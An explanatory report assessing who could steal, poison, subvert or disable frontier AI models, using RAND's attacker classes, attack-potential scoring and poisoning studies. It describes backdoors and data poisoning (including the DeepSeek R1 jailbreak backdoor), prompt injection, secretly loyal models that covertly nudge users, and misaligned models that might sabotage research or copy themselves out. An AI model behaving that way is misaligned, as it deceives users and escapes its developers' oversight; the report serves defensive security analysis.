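# Who could carry out sophisticated attacks on AI systems

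## What is a sophisticated attack on an AI system?

A sophisticated attack on an AI system is an attempt to steal, tamper with or disable an advanced AI model, using means that few people or organisations have. The usual targets are frontier developers, which are companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that train models at or near the best current capability. Examples include copying the file that holds a finished model and secretly training a model to favour a foreign government. Many people might want to carry out such attacks, but very few could, mostly because of how companies build models and who handles them during development.

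### From raw text to a running model

A modern AI model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple processing units joined by connections of varying strength. These strengths are numbers called weights, which training sets automatically. At each step of training, the model makes a prediction, software measures the error, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the next prediction slightly better. After billions or trillions of examples, the weights encode what the model can do. Anyone with a copy of them can run the model without its developer.

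The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, divides AI development into six stages. Developers and hired data workers first collect and filter text, images and other material, largely from the internet. In pre-training, developers then train the model on this mostly public data. This takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, which some developers own and others rent. In post-training, people write good answers for the model to imitate, or reward it for some answers and penalise it for others, so this stage needs less computing and far more human labour. Most of the data used in post-training is private.

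The remaining stages turn the model into a product. Engineers surround it with filters, web access and other software, then put it on servers where customers reach it through a website or an API, which lets one program call another. After release, they keep training it on what they learn from its use. Building a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

The training pipeline is the data, code, machines and people that turn raw text into a finished model. An attacker could interfere at almost any point in it, or afterwards on the servers that run the model, but different people can reach different parts.

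| Part | Who can ordinarily reach it | What an attacker could do there |
|---|---|---|
| Public data | Anyone who can publish on the web | Plant harmful examples for the developer to collect |
| Private data | Staff, contractors, data suppliers | Plant examples with some knowledge of the developer's filters |
| Training code | Researchers and engineers | Copy the techniques, or add faults that slow the work |
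| Weights | The systems that run the model and the staff who manage them | Copy them, or swap in a doctored version |
| Servers | Operations staff and hosting companies; customers from outside | Cut off the service, or use it as a route to the weights |
| Chips | Makers, shippers, data-centre workers | Tamper with the equipment, or read signals that leak from it |
| Staff | Colleagues, recruiters, friends, foreign agents | Bribe, threaten or question them, or get a candidate hired |

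Many ways of attacking an AI system have little to do with hacking in the usual sense. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 study by the American research organisation RAND, lists 38 ways to steal a model's weights and sorts them into nine categories. They include exploiting unpatched software and guessing passwords, but also wiretaps, extortion, compromising suppliers and armed break-ins. RAND found evidence that attackers had used the great majority of them in the real world, mostly against targets other than AI companies. Strong protection against one category does not protect against the others.

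### Theft, tampering and shutdown

Security experts have long sorted attacks by the property of a system that they break. An attack on confidentiality exposes secrets, an attack on integrity alters the system without authority, and an attack on availability stops it from working when people need it. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) applies this division to frontier models, where the three kinds of attack differ in what the attacker gains and how soon the victim notices.

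Attacks on confidentiality are thefts, and the most valuable target is the model's weights. RAND argues that a thief who copies the weights avoids paying for the chips, data and research needed to produce them. It cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, compared with an estimated running cost of less than half a cent per thousand tokens (word fragments, roughly 750 words' worth). To run the model, the thief also needs computing power and the model's architecture, the structure that exists before training begins, which the weights themselves may reveal. Nobody can then monitor or restrict how the thief uses the model. In a similar case in early 2023, a language model from Meta, among the most capable of its time, leaked online, and no one could recall the copies.

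Algorithmic insights, the techniques and design know-how that make training or models better, are also worth stealing. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports that, because of better algorithms, the computing power a language model needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. The techniques behind such gains are spread across code, design documents, chat messages and people's heads, and some are small enough to pass on in conversation. The experts consulted for the study thought that even an idea as important as the attention mechanism, which underlies today's language models, could leak through an overheard phone call. A thief who can train models can use a stolen technique to improve every model they train afterwards, whereas stolen weights provide one model, ready to use.

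An attacker can also acquire some of a model's abilities more slowly through distillation, which means training another model on its outputs. RAND counts distillation among the threats to weights, even though the attacker never obtains the weights file, because the resulting model partly imitates the original.

Attacks on integrity change a model without taking it. Banerjee and Aarne distinguish sabotage, which makes a model worse at its work, from subversion, which makes it work for somebody else. Sabotage might make a model less intelligent or more expensive to run. Developers routinely test for both effects, so they have a fair chance of noticing.

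The crudest form of subversion is a systematic political slant, which an evaluator can find by asking enough questions on sensitive subjects. A backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that a model shows only when a chosen trigger appears, is harder to find because tests that don't contain the trigger won't reveal it. Banerjee and Aarne give the example of a military drone that performs normally until it detects a particular marking on the battlefield and then fails to engage the target.

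The usual way to achieve either is data poisoning, which means placing harmful examples in the training data so that the model learns something its developer did not intend. In 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator put malicious text into public code repositories. The Chinese developer DeepSeek used those repositories to train its R1 model, and the text left a backdoor that let users bypass the model's safety guardrails. Pliny worked alone, had no access to the company, and could not control whether the text would survive DeepSeek's filters. Banerjee and Aarne describe this sort of poisoning as scattering material widely and hoping. The best-known integrity attack on a major model was therefore hardly sophisticated, which shows that the kind of damage alone does not determine how demanding an attack is.

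The most ambitious form of subversion is to deliberately give a model a secret loyalty, a hidden disposition to advance a particular actor's interests. That actor, called the principal, may not be the person who tampered with the model. For example, an engineer might alter the model on behalf of an intelligence service, in which case the principal is the state.

An attacker who plants an ordinary backdoor fixes both the trigger and the harmful response in advance, whereas one who instils a secret loyalty, as *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* explains, gives the model a goal and leaves the rest to it. The model has to work out who the principal is and what the principal wants, judge when it is safe to act, and choose an action that would help. Some cases fall in between, such as a loyalty that stays inactive until somebody enters a password. In a later essay, *How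 much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* (2026), Banerjee imagines a model that answers 99 per cent of questions honestly and helpfully, but gently nudges people toward North Korea's point of view in conversations about the Korean peninsula, nuclear policy or sanctions.

Banerjee and Aarne judged that the models of early 2026 lacked the awareness and independence to scheme on a principal's behalf, but that later models might soon have both. Banerjee's essay cites two experiments in which researchers have already trained limited loyalties into models. The models behaved as intended, without odd behaviour elsewhere that would have revealed the loyalties. The experiments show that someone who controls a model's training can do this on a small scale, but not whether anyone could do it to a frontier model while its developer was watching.

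Availability attacks stop the system from working. The standard example is a denial-of-service attack, in which the attacker floods a data centre with so much traffic that real customers cannot get through. The victim notices at once. Developers also lose revenue and customers during outages, so Banerjee and Aarne think the market already rewards good defences against these attacks, much more than it rewards protecting integrity. The theft or subversion of a model may go unnoticed for months, and most of the worry about sophisticated attackers concerns these two threats.

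### Jailbreaks, prompt injection and AI as a weapon

Most of what the press calls attacks on AI are jailbreaks and prompt injections. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a classification from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, uses nearly the same three headings, with "privacy" in place of confidentiality, but adds a fourth for misuse. The typical misuse is a jailbreak, in which a user words a request so that the model produces something its developer told it to refuse. Prompt injection works because a language model receives its instructions and its data through the same channel. A user can type text that overrides the instructions of the company running the service, or an outsider can hide such text in a web page that the model will later read.

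Jailbreaks can do real harm, but anyone with an account can attempt one. A jailbreak also leaves the model unchanged for other users, whereas poisoning makes a lasting change that affects everyone who uses the model.

The distinction between prompting a model and carrying out a more sophisticated attack is sometimes unclear. Pliny's backdoor worked as a jailbreak for anyone who knew about it, and RAND's list of ways to get a model's weights includes a prompt that could make the developer's own systems run an attacker's code. In both cases the prompt is one step in a larger operation, and who could be behind it depends on the whole operation.

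Using AI to attack others, such as a hospital or bank, is a further category. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, criminal groups and state-linked attackers already use general-purpose AI in their cyber operations. These operations count as attacks on AI systems only when the target is an AI developer.

### Capability, access and motive

A threat actor is a person, group, organisation or state that could deliberately attack a system. Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks by, among other things, the attacker's goals, capabilities, access and knowledge. Banerjee and Aarne profile each kind of attacker in similar terms and add the consequences of getting caught. To assess who could carry out a given attack, these factors can be reduced to capability, access and motive. Capability is the skill, money, staff, computing power and knowledge an actor can use. RAND ranks it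 in five classes, from lone amateurs to the top-priority operations of leading states. Access is a way to reach the target. Motive is a reason to act that outweighs the cost and the risk of discovery.

To steal a frontier developer's training recipe and build a competing model from it, an attacker needs resources, access and a motive, and lacking any one of these is enough to rule an actor out. An engineer with a grudge may know the recipe but has no data centre, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that a recipe is valuable only to an actor with the computing power, data and talent to carry it out. A rival firm has a data centre and a strong reason to want the recipe, but cannot see it. A company that rents chips to the developer might have the machines, the engineers and a way in, but still decide that it would lose far more in business and lawsuits than it could gain.

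Neither the engineer nor the rival could carry out a sophisticated attack alone, but the engineer can sell the recipe to the rival, and together they have everything they need. This is why insiders matter so much. An insider is anyone with legitimate access to an organisation's systems, premises or information, including contractors and chief executives as well as ordinary employees. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) lists personal grievance, ideology, and espionage or sabotage for a foreign adversary as motives that might lead an insider to act against the organisation. In the last case, the insider provides the access and a government provides nearly everything else the attack needs.

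Motive also affects who the suspects are for each attack. Banerjee and Aarne leave criminal gangs out of their main suspects for tampering, because it is much easier to make money from ransomware than from a subverted model. Gangs are possible suspects for the theft of weights, which they could sell. Each attack therefore has its own pool of attackers, made up of all the threat actors who are able to carry it out and have some reason to do so.

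This report tests the claim that the more demanding an attack is, the fewer actors can carry it out, until mostly insiders, large firms and states remain. In his essay, Banerjee comes close to making this claim about secret loyalties. He worries most about the leaders of AI companies, who can reach the training systems and have the authority to bypass security checks, and about states that have placed people inside those companies. If the claim is right, defenders can concentrate on a short list of suspects. It would be wrong if the hard attacks were easier than they look, or if AI tools began to supply the skills that outsiders now lack.

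## How are attackers ranked by what they can do?

Several studies of AI security use the same scale, first published in RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights*. The scale sorts attacking operations into five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5. The figures for each class are rough upper limits.

| Class | People | Time | Budget for the operation | What the attackers start with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
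| OC1: amateur attempts | One person with limited professional expertise | Several days | $1,000 | No infrastructure, no access to the target |
| OC2: professional opportunistic efforts | One broadly capable professional | Several weeks | $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure, no access |
| OC3: crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Several months | $1 million (far less for an insider) | Major hacking infrastructure but no access; an insider has significant access |
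| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people skilled in hacking, spying, physical operations and so on | A year | $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state resources, such as legal cover and intercepted communications |
| OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | State-level infrastructure and access built up over decades |

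The classes rank operations rather than actors. A skilled hacking group's untargeted attacks count as OC2, while an operation in which it spends months on one company counts as OC3. According to RAND, the top cyber powers can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, whereas OC5 covers only the handful they care about most. The strength of a government's attack on an AI developer therefore depends on how much it wants the developer's model weights compared with its other targets.

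By definition, each class includes the abilities of the classes below it. The steps between classes are large and uneven. From OC4 to OC5, the staff grows tenfold and the budget a hundredfold. RAND describes the classes as thresholds along a continuum, so many real operations will fall between them.

### What the scores mean

RAND's researchers estimated how well each class of attacker could carry out the 38 methods of stealing weights. They interviewed 32 experts. Fourteen worked at frontier AI companies, six worked in government national security, and the rest were security specialists from industry, independent AI experts and two specialists in insider threats. The experts gave first estimates, commented on drafts and argued over the results at workshops. Most commented on fewer than half of the methods, and the researchers encouraged them to focus on scores they thought were wrong. Some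 scores may therefore reflect a lack of objections as much as independent estimates.

Each score runs from 1 to 5 and stands for a chance of success. A score of 1 means up to 20 per cent, 5 means more than 80 per cent, and each score in between covers 20 percentage points. RAND gave the example of attacks on a model's machine-learning stack, the software developers use to build and run it. An amateur might have a less than 20 per cent chance of finding and exploiting a flaw there, compared with more than 80 per cent for the most capable state.

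| Method | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trick staff into helping | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Exploit known flaws in software that nobody has updated | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Find and exploit a zero-day, a flaw unknown to the software's maker | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Exploit flaws in the machine-learning stack | 1 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Bribe staff | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Imitate the model through distillation | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
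| Get an agent hired | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Read signals that leak from equipment | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Seize the site by military force | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

These numbers are for one operation against an average technology company with ordinary commercial security, not a heavily guarded AI laboratory. But if a method consists of defeating a particular defence, the experts assumed that the target had that defence. They also assumed the most capable attacker in each class. An attack counted as a success if it directly helped the thief toward the weights, even if other steps remained.

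The scores also reflect the attacker's willingness to act. RAND asked whether the weakness would exist, whether the attacker could exploit it, and whether the attacker would go ahead given the cost and risk. A leading state could presumably overrun an office building, so its score of 2 for a military takeover probably reflects reluctance more than inability. An attacker with a low score may therefore have the means to attack but, for now, not enough reason to do so.

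A method with a low score can still be dangerous, because many people may try it. If 50 amateurs each have an independent 5 per cent chance of success, which would be a score of 1, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92 per cent. High scores can overstate the risk when an attack has several steps. If a theft requires three steps and the attacker has a 70 per cent chance at each, the whole operation succeeds only about a third of the time.

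With those cautions, the full table gives a first answer to who could steal a model. Amateurs have a better than 20 per cent chance with 10 of the 38 methods, and lone professionals with 15. The number rises to 29 for OC3, 37 for OC4 and 38 for OC5. For a better than 60 per cent chance, the numbers are 0, 2, 13, 18 and 29, in the same order. At both thresholds, a syndicate's resources or an insider's access makes a large difference.

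Only a few attack methods are available solely to states. RAND counts eight that are probably infeasible below OC4, although nine rows of its table fit that description. They include getting an agent hired, evading physical access controls and breaking in with armed force. A thief needs only enough methods to reach the weights. By RAND's scores, most amateurs couldn't do that against a company with ordinary security, but crime syndicates and insiders might. Stronger defences would rule out more attackers, and RAND designed a matching set of security levels, SL1 to SL5, on that principle.

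The scores date from 2024, and RAND marked seven of the methods as liable to change very rapidly, including all five that are specific to AI.

### The same scale for stolen ideas

Two years later, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues applied the same five classes to the theft of algorithmic insights. They listed 44 methods, six of them new. The new methods suit insights that people remember and display on their screens. They include watching over a researcher's shoulder, drawing out secrets in conversation and exploiting what former employees know. Twenty experts took part, ten at a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 and ten remotely.

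The experts thought that even amateurs (OC1) could use passwords that staff had left exposed, badly configured systems, former employees, social engineering (tricking staff into helping) and tampering with outside software that developers build into their own. These attacks rely mainly on the defender's mistakes, so they take little skill. Tampering with hardware was less feasible for amateurs, who seldom have the physical access or manufacturing connections it requires.

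An insight such as a training recipe may sit on dozens of laptops and could leak from any of them, while a developer can keep weights on a few guarded servers. This somewhat weakens the idea of a short list of capable attackers, but an amateur who stole a recipe would still have to pass it to someone with the means to use it.

The scores from the two studies can't be compared directly, so they don't show whether amateurs became more capable between 2024 and 2026. In 2024 the experts gave amateurs the lowest score for tampering with software that a company builds into its own code, whereas the 2026 experts considered this attack open to everyone. However, the panel, the target and the scoring method had all changed. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues collected yes-or-no judgements and converted the totals to a five-point scale. A high score on that scale means that many experts thought an attack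 feasible, not that it had a high chance of success.

### What a single scale hides

OC3 is the oddest of the five classes because it combines attackers with opposite strengths. It includes both a crime syndicate with ten professionals and a million dollars but no inside access, and a disgruntled researcher who has little besides inside access. RAND grouped them because robust protection against either requires a similar investment. The grouping is useful for planning a security budget but less so for identifying suspects.

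Each score describes whichever OC3 attacker would do best at that method, so the OC3 column probably combines the syndicate's skill at finding zero-days with the insider's physical access to machines. There may be no single attacker with both, unless the syndicate recruits the insider.

Insiders are also an exception to the rule that each class includes the abilities of those below it. A senior researcher already has access that an intelligence agency running an OC4 operation must first obtain. RAND scores such an operation as having a 40 to 60 per cent chance of getting an agent hired and a 60 to 80 per cent chance of succeeding with bribery.

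An AI model that turned against its developer would be even harder to place in one of the five classes. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, use the OC5 figures to describe the main adversary, but they also list, as a distinct form of insider threat, misaligned or compromised models that might sabotage research or copy themselves out of the company. Such a model might have deep access and considerable skill but no staff or budget in the usual sense, so the figures that define the classes are little help in judging how dangerous it would be.

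The scores are least certain for the most capable attackers, because experts agreed far less about OC4 and OC5 than about OC1 to OC3. They also agreed less about physical break-ins, attacks through suppliers and human spying than about ordinary hacking. They disagreed especially about signals leaking from equipment and about whether attackers have a ready supply of zero-days. RAND's table gives only the combined scores, so a 3 might mean that every expert expected roughly even odds, or that half thought an attack easy and the other half nearly impossible.

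Evidence about the best operations is limited because they stay hidden. Most intrusions by advanced groups last for years before discovery, and many national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the top state attacks they knew of had never become public. A tally of known cases would therefore underrate states. Secrecy also makes the experts' claims hard to check. A documented case can prove that a class of attacker is able to do something, but the lack of one proves very little. RAND warned that its assessments might underestimate the threat. That is a sensible assumption for a defender, but it leaves the gap in capability between a crime syndicate and a leading state uncertain.

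Budgets can also mislead, because money is a much better measure of what an operation costs to run than of who can start one. Security analysts often estimate the difficulty of an attack by its price, for example $500,000 to buy or develop a way of taking over a computer through the Chrome browser. But a state that already has such a tool, along with the staff and infrastructure to use it, pays much less for each further attack. A rich company that set aside $1 billion would still not be capable of an OC5 operation, because it would lack the decades of accumulated access and the protection of a government.

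The scale focuses on the theft of model weights. RAND left out data poisoning because it seldom helps a thief reach the weights, and none of the five definitions includes skill in training AI models. An attacker who wants to give a model a secret loyalty needs that skill, and may need very little of what the scale measures. An OC5 operation could probably recruit people who can train models, but the classes don't show whether an OC3 attacker could.

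### Scoring the attack instead of the attacker

An older method starts from the attack and works out what an attacker would need to carry it out. In the Common Criteria (2022), an international scheme for testing the security of computer products, an evaluator estimates the "attack potential" an attack requires, then checks whether the product would resist attackers with that potential. ENISA's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards and Similar Devices* (2025) still applies the method as official European Union guidance, and the car industry has its own version.

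The evaluator gives points for five factors: time, expertise, knowledge of the target, opportunity and equipment. *Model the System from Adversary Viewpoint* (2014) explains that knowledge of the target is separate from general expertise. An expert hacker may know nothing about how a particular company trains its models. Opportunity means access to the target, which can be brief even when the attack takes a long time to prepare. The official definition of attack potential also includes motivation, but it is not one of the five factors.

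Pliny's backdoor in DeepSeek's R1 model is a convenient example because it needed only public knowledge and no inside access. The points below come from the car industry's version, as given in *Automotive Hardware Attacks* (2026), except the value for public knowledge, which comes from *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems* (2023). The ratings for time and expertise assume that an expert needed up to a month to develop the attack and that a merely proficient imitator could repeat it within a week.

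| Factor | Points available | First attacker | Imitator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Up to a day 0, a week 1, a month 4, six months 17, longer 19 | 4 | 1 |
| Expertise | Layperson 0, proficient 3, expert 6, multiple experts 8 | 6 | 3 |
| Knowledge of the target | Public 0, more if the information is restricted | 0 | 0 |
| Opportunity | Unlimited 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Equipment | Standard 0, specialised 4, bespoke 7, multiple bespoke 9 | 0 | 0 |
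| Total | | 10 | 4 |

A total of 0 to 9 is rated "basic", 10 to 13 "enhanced-basic", 14 to 19 "moderate", 20 to 24 "high", and 25 or more "beyond high". The first attack therefore just reaches the second-lowest band, and the imitation falls in the lowest. If the evaluator rated Pliny as proficient rather than expert, the first attack's total would drop to 7, which is also in the lowest band. These totals fit the impression that the attack was not sophisticated, but they measure the effort of an attempt that works and leave out the luck Pliny needed.

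The imitator's lower total shows an advantage of this method, that it accounts for changes in difficulty. Once someone publishes an attack, others need less time and expertise to repeat it. *Automotive Hardware Attacks* calculates that this can move a score by up to 16 points, and that a change in the attacker's position can move the points for opportunity by up to 10. Either shift can move an attack across more than one band. RAND's scores, by contrast, record the experts' views at one time.

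The older Common Criteria method distinguishes well between a hobbyist and a professional, but poorly among the most capable attackers. An attack that needs experts in several fields for up to six months scores 25 (17 for the time and 8 for the expertise) before the evaluator considers anything else, which puts it in the highest band. A crime syndicate could manage an operation of that size, but the band is open-ended, so it also includes a ten-year effort by a thousand government specialists. RAND's classes were made to separate a professional from a state.

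There is also some reason to doubt the exact points. The official Common Criteria guidance describes them as "not mathematically proven", and evaluators are expected to adjust them for different technologies. Published versions also differ. An attack that takes up to six months gets 17 points for time in one of the car industry papers and 10 in the other, which is enough to lower a rating from "high" to "enhanced-basic".

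Evaluators have to improvise further to apply the method to AI. *Security of the Image Processing Pipeline for Camera-based Sensing in Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), which rates published attacks on the cameras of self-driving cars, measures opportunity by the distance at which researchers tested each attack. It rates knowledge by how much the researchers assumed the attacker knew about the system's inner workings. Distance would mean little for an attack on a training pipeline, so an evaluator would have to ask instead which systems the attacker can log in to or whose data the developer collects.

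The most serious problem with adding up points is that a low score on one requirement can offset a high score on another. For example, an attack might take ten minutes, an ordinary laptop, public information and no particular skill, but work only from inside a guarded server room. It would score 10 points for difficult opportunity and zero for the other four factors, the same total as Pliny's backdoor. But perhaps a few dozen people can enter the server room, while anyone with the skill and an internet connection could have attempted the backdoor.

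## Which attacks need inside access or deep knowledge?

The access needed to attack an AI system ranges from an internet connection to control of the developer's own machines. An attack can require a lot of access, knowledge, skill or money without requiring much of the others. For example, wrecking a data centre may be cheap but require rare knowledge, and swapping one model for another takes modest skill but exceptional access. The attacks below are listed roughly from least to most demanding.

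### Poisoning public data

Anyone who can publish on the web can try to poison pre-training data. Until recently, researchers assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed share of that data, such as 0.1 per cent. This assumption made large models look fairly safe, because developers train them on more text. A model with 13 billion parameters (roughly, its weights) might train on 260 billion tokens. At 0.1 per cent, an attacker would need to control 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each.

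*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested the assumption by training 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. The standard amount of training text was about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through each model's training data. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the standard amount of text, to see whether more clean data would protect them, and ran every combination three times.

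The poison planted a backdoor that made the model produce gibberish whenever a chosen phrase appeared. The researchers measured how much the phrase raised the perplexity of the model's output, which is higher for less predictable text. A rise of 50 meant the text had visibly broken down. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size by the end of training, but 100 documents were not enough. The 250 documents made up 0.0035 per cent of the smallest model's training tokens and 0.00016 per cent of the largest's.

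The result was surprising because the largest models had seen more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, which should have diluted the poison. A likely explanation is that larger models need fewer examples to learn something, and this roughly cancels the dilution. If so, an attacker needs about the same amount of poisoned text as models grow, while the developer has more text to check.

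However, a backdoor that makes a model produce gibberish is far from a useful attack. Anthropic, whose researchers took part in the study, chose this behaviour partly because they could measure it straight after pre-training. Anthropic also notes that earlier researchers had found it harder to make models write insecure code or ignore their safety rules. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoor would survive realistic post-training. When they planted a different backdoor, which made a model switch from English to German, further training on clean text slowly weakened it.

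The largest model in the 250-document poisoning experiments was much smaller than frontier models. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) concludes that the experiments make poisoning more plausible but do not prove that 250 documents could teach a frontier model something as complex as smuggling out data. Banerjee and Aarne went beyond the evidence in taking the result to suggest that a small number of documents can poison a model of any size.

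Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) filled one of these gaps in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They poisoned only the pre-training data of models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, then used clean post-training to turn each model into an agent, which carries out tasks on a computer. The backdoor, which made the agent run a harmful command, survived this training. With about 500,000 poisoned documents and the more effective of two kinds of trigger, the largest model ran the command at least once in 32 attempts on 93 per cent of test prompts. The smallest did so on 13 per cent.

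With the less effective trigger, the largest model's figure was only about 10 per cent. When the researchers cut the number of poisoned documents to 2,500, the figure fell to 1.4 per cent in a single training run. That is still ten times as many documents as Souly and colleagues needed. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different models and measures, but it suggests that useful backdoors require far more poisoned documents than backdoors that produce gibberish. Hu and colleagues leave open whether an attacker could plant anything more complex than a fixed response and have it last as well.

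### Why outsiders can't control what happens to their poison

For an outsider, getting documents into the training data may be a bigger obstacle than producing enough of them, because other people control each step. A website has to accept the text, the program that collects web pages has to save it, and the developer's filters have to let it through.

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated the odds for comments on web pages. They worked with saved copies of pages and publicly available filters, so they did not have to post anything on live sites. About 3.4 per cent of the pages had comment sections. Of the comments they inserted, 72 per cent survived when software converted the pages to plain text, and 5.5 per cent of the pages with surviving comments passed the filters. Multiplying the three gives

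0.034 × 0.72 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013,

or about 0.13 per cent. To get 250 poisoned pages into the training data, an attacker would have to try nearly 200,000.

Graf and colleagues think automated posting could do this. It is certainly cheaper than breaking into a company, but posting on that scale may attract attention, and the attacker would not know which pages had passed the filters. The odds of success against a particular frontier developer are also uncertain, because its filters may be stricter than the public ones.

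Poisoned text that gets into the training data may still have little effect. In a separate experiment, Graf and colleagues trained small models on poison that favoured one company over a competitor, such as Boeing over Airbus. After post-training, a model with 65 million parameters kept about 40 per cent of the bias, while one with 709 million kept less than 15 per cent. Hu and colleagues found the opposite trend, with larger models retaining the poison better. A mild preference differs from a backdoor, and all these models were small, so I would not extend either trend to frontier models.

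Money is hardly an obstacle to poisoning a public dataset. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) puts the cost of poisoning 0.01 per cent of LAION-400M, a public collection of about 400 million captioned images, at about $60. The cost is this low only if the attacker knows which collection a developer will use, and frontier developers have good reason to keep that secret.

### The DeepSeek case

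The backdoor in DeepSeek's R1 shows how few resources an attempt can take and how hard it is to confirm that one has worked. *Poison in the Pipeline* (Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator, 2025) attributes the backdoor to a public repository containing jailbreaks for more than 25 models. In July 2024, a participant in an online discussion predicted that planted text would take about six months to affect new models, because developers retrain only at intervals. In early 2025, users found that a particular request made R1 drop its safety rules, even when the model had no internet access.

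Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator concluded that R1 must have learned this from the repository. That is a reasonable inference, especially if the model really was offline, but they based it on the model's behaviour rather than on DeepSeek's training data.

In a similar episode around the same time, Pliny got Alibaba's Qwen 2.5-Max to produce obscene song lyrics. The model had used a search tool to find Pliny's text online. Some observers called this data poisoning too, but Vitaly Simonovich, a security researcher who spoke to The Stack, classed it as indirect prompt injection, which leaves the model itself unchanged.

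The DeepSeek case is therefore probably an example of successful poisoning by an outsider. Banerjee and Aarne expect terrorist groups, which tend to have small budgets and limited technical skill, to choose crude poisoning of this kind if they attack AI systems at all.

### Disrupting a data centre

Seriously damaging a frontier developer may not cost much, if a claim from the American consultancy Gladstone AI is right. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) describes one such attack. According to TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*, it could cost as little as $20,000 and put a $2 billion data centre out of action for six months to a year. *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* (Arnold, 2025) puts the cost at less than $20,000.

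Outsiders can't check the figure because the published version leaves out the details. Harris and Harris spent a year on the study, interviewed more than 100 specialists and visited data centres with former special forces soldiers, so they had better information than most. But an alarming figure also helped their case for much tighter security.

The idea behind the claim is plausible. A data centre relies on components that can take months to replace, such as generators and transformers, and many of them come from China. Destroying the right one would cause damage far out of proportion to its price. Harris and Harris also expect China to delay replacement parts if it thinks the United States is close to building superintelligence (AI far more capable than people).

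If the claim is true, an attacker could disable $100,000 worth of data centre for every dollar spent. On RAND's scale, $20,000 is twice the budget of a lone professional (OC2) and a small fraction of a crime syndicate's (OC3). Serious attacks are therefore not always expensive, and a defender would be wrong to rule out suspects because they have small budgets.

But $20,000 is presumably the cost for someone who already knows what to attack. Besides the money, an attacker needs the expertise to identify the critical component, a way to reach it, and the willingness to risk a long prison sentence. An engineer who has worked on such buildings might have the knowledge but no motive, while many people with a motive would not know what to attack.

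flyingpenguin's *Datacenters Are America's National Security Blunder Vulnerable to Small Drones*, a post on a security blog, reports that Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and damaged a third in Bahrain on 1 March 2026. The strikes took down two of the three zones in Amazon's Emirati cloud region, and Amazon's backup arrangements failed because they relied on the zones not failing together. A state carried out these strikes using military force, so they don't confirm Gladstone's figure, but they show that an attacker can shut down a major data centre without any knowledge of AI.

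It also shows that an attacker who wants to own or control a model gains only a delay from such an attack.

### Stealing insights and weights

Some algorithmic insights can be obtained with hardly any theft. Harris and Harris found that Silicon Valley gossip was a "surprisingly reliable" guide to what frontier developers would do next, for people with the right contacts. One researcher told them of a running joke that the researcher's own company was the leading Chinese AI lab, because China was probably spying on everything it did.

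Access is therefore the easier part, at least for small pieces of know-how. The thief has to understand AI research well enough to recognise which remark or line of code matters, since a frontier developer tries many ideas that fail. A complete training recipe is harder to collect than a single trick. An outsider with the right friends could learn an insight for very little money, but might then need hundreds of millions of dollars to exploit it.

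Stealing a model's weights, by contrast, requires access but no understanding of how the model works. The hard part is reaching the file, by breaking into guarded servers or recruiting someone who manages them. Most amateurs couldn't do this, according to RAND's scores.

Some attacks also need physical proximity and special equipment. Arnold repeats an example from Gladstone in which attackers could work out a small model's architecture from its hardware's power consumption. That falls far short of recovering all the weights of a frontier model, which fits the low scores RAND gave this kind of attack. Distillation requires no break-in, but it produces only an imitation and suits rival companies better than most other attackers.

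Harris and Harris heard from insiders at AI companies that foreign states were regularly stealing frontier weights, and concluded that China had almost certainly penetrated every leading American developer. The public cases they cite in support include phishing emails sent to OpenAI staff, a Google engineer's theft of trade secrets, and the theft of a key that opened customer data in Microsoft's cloud. These cases show that capable attackers are interested and sometimes get in, but none is a theft of frontier weights. The claim that states regularly steal weights depends on anonymous interviews. It may well be true, since the best operations rarely become public, but it isn't a good basis for estimating how difficult the theft is.

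### Tampering with post-training data

Most post-training data is private, so poisoning it usually requires an insider at the developer or one of its suppliers. Banerjee and Aarne think inside access also makes success more likely, because an insider can find out how the company filters its data, which an outsider has to guess. They also suspect that companies check post-training data less carefully than web text, where they expect attacks.

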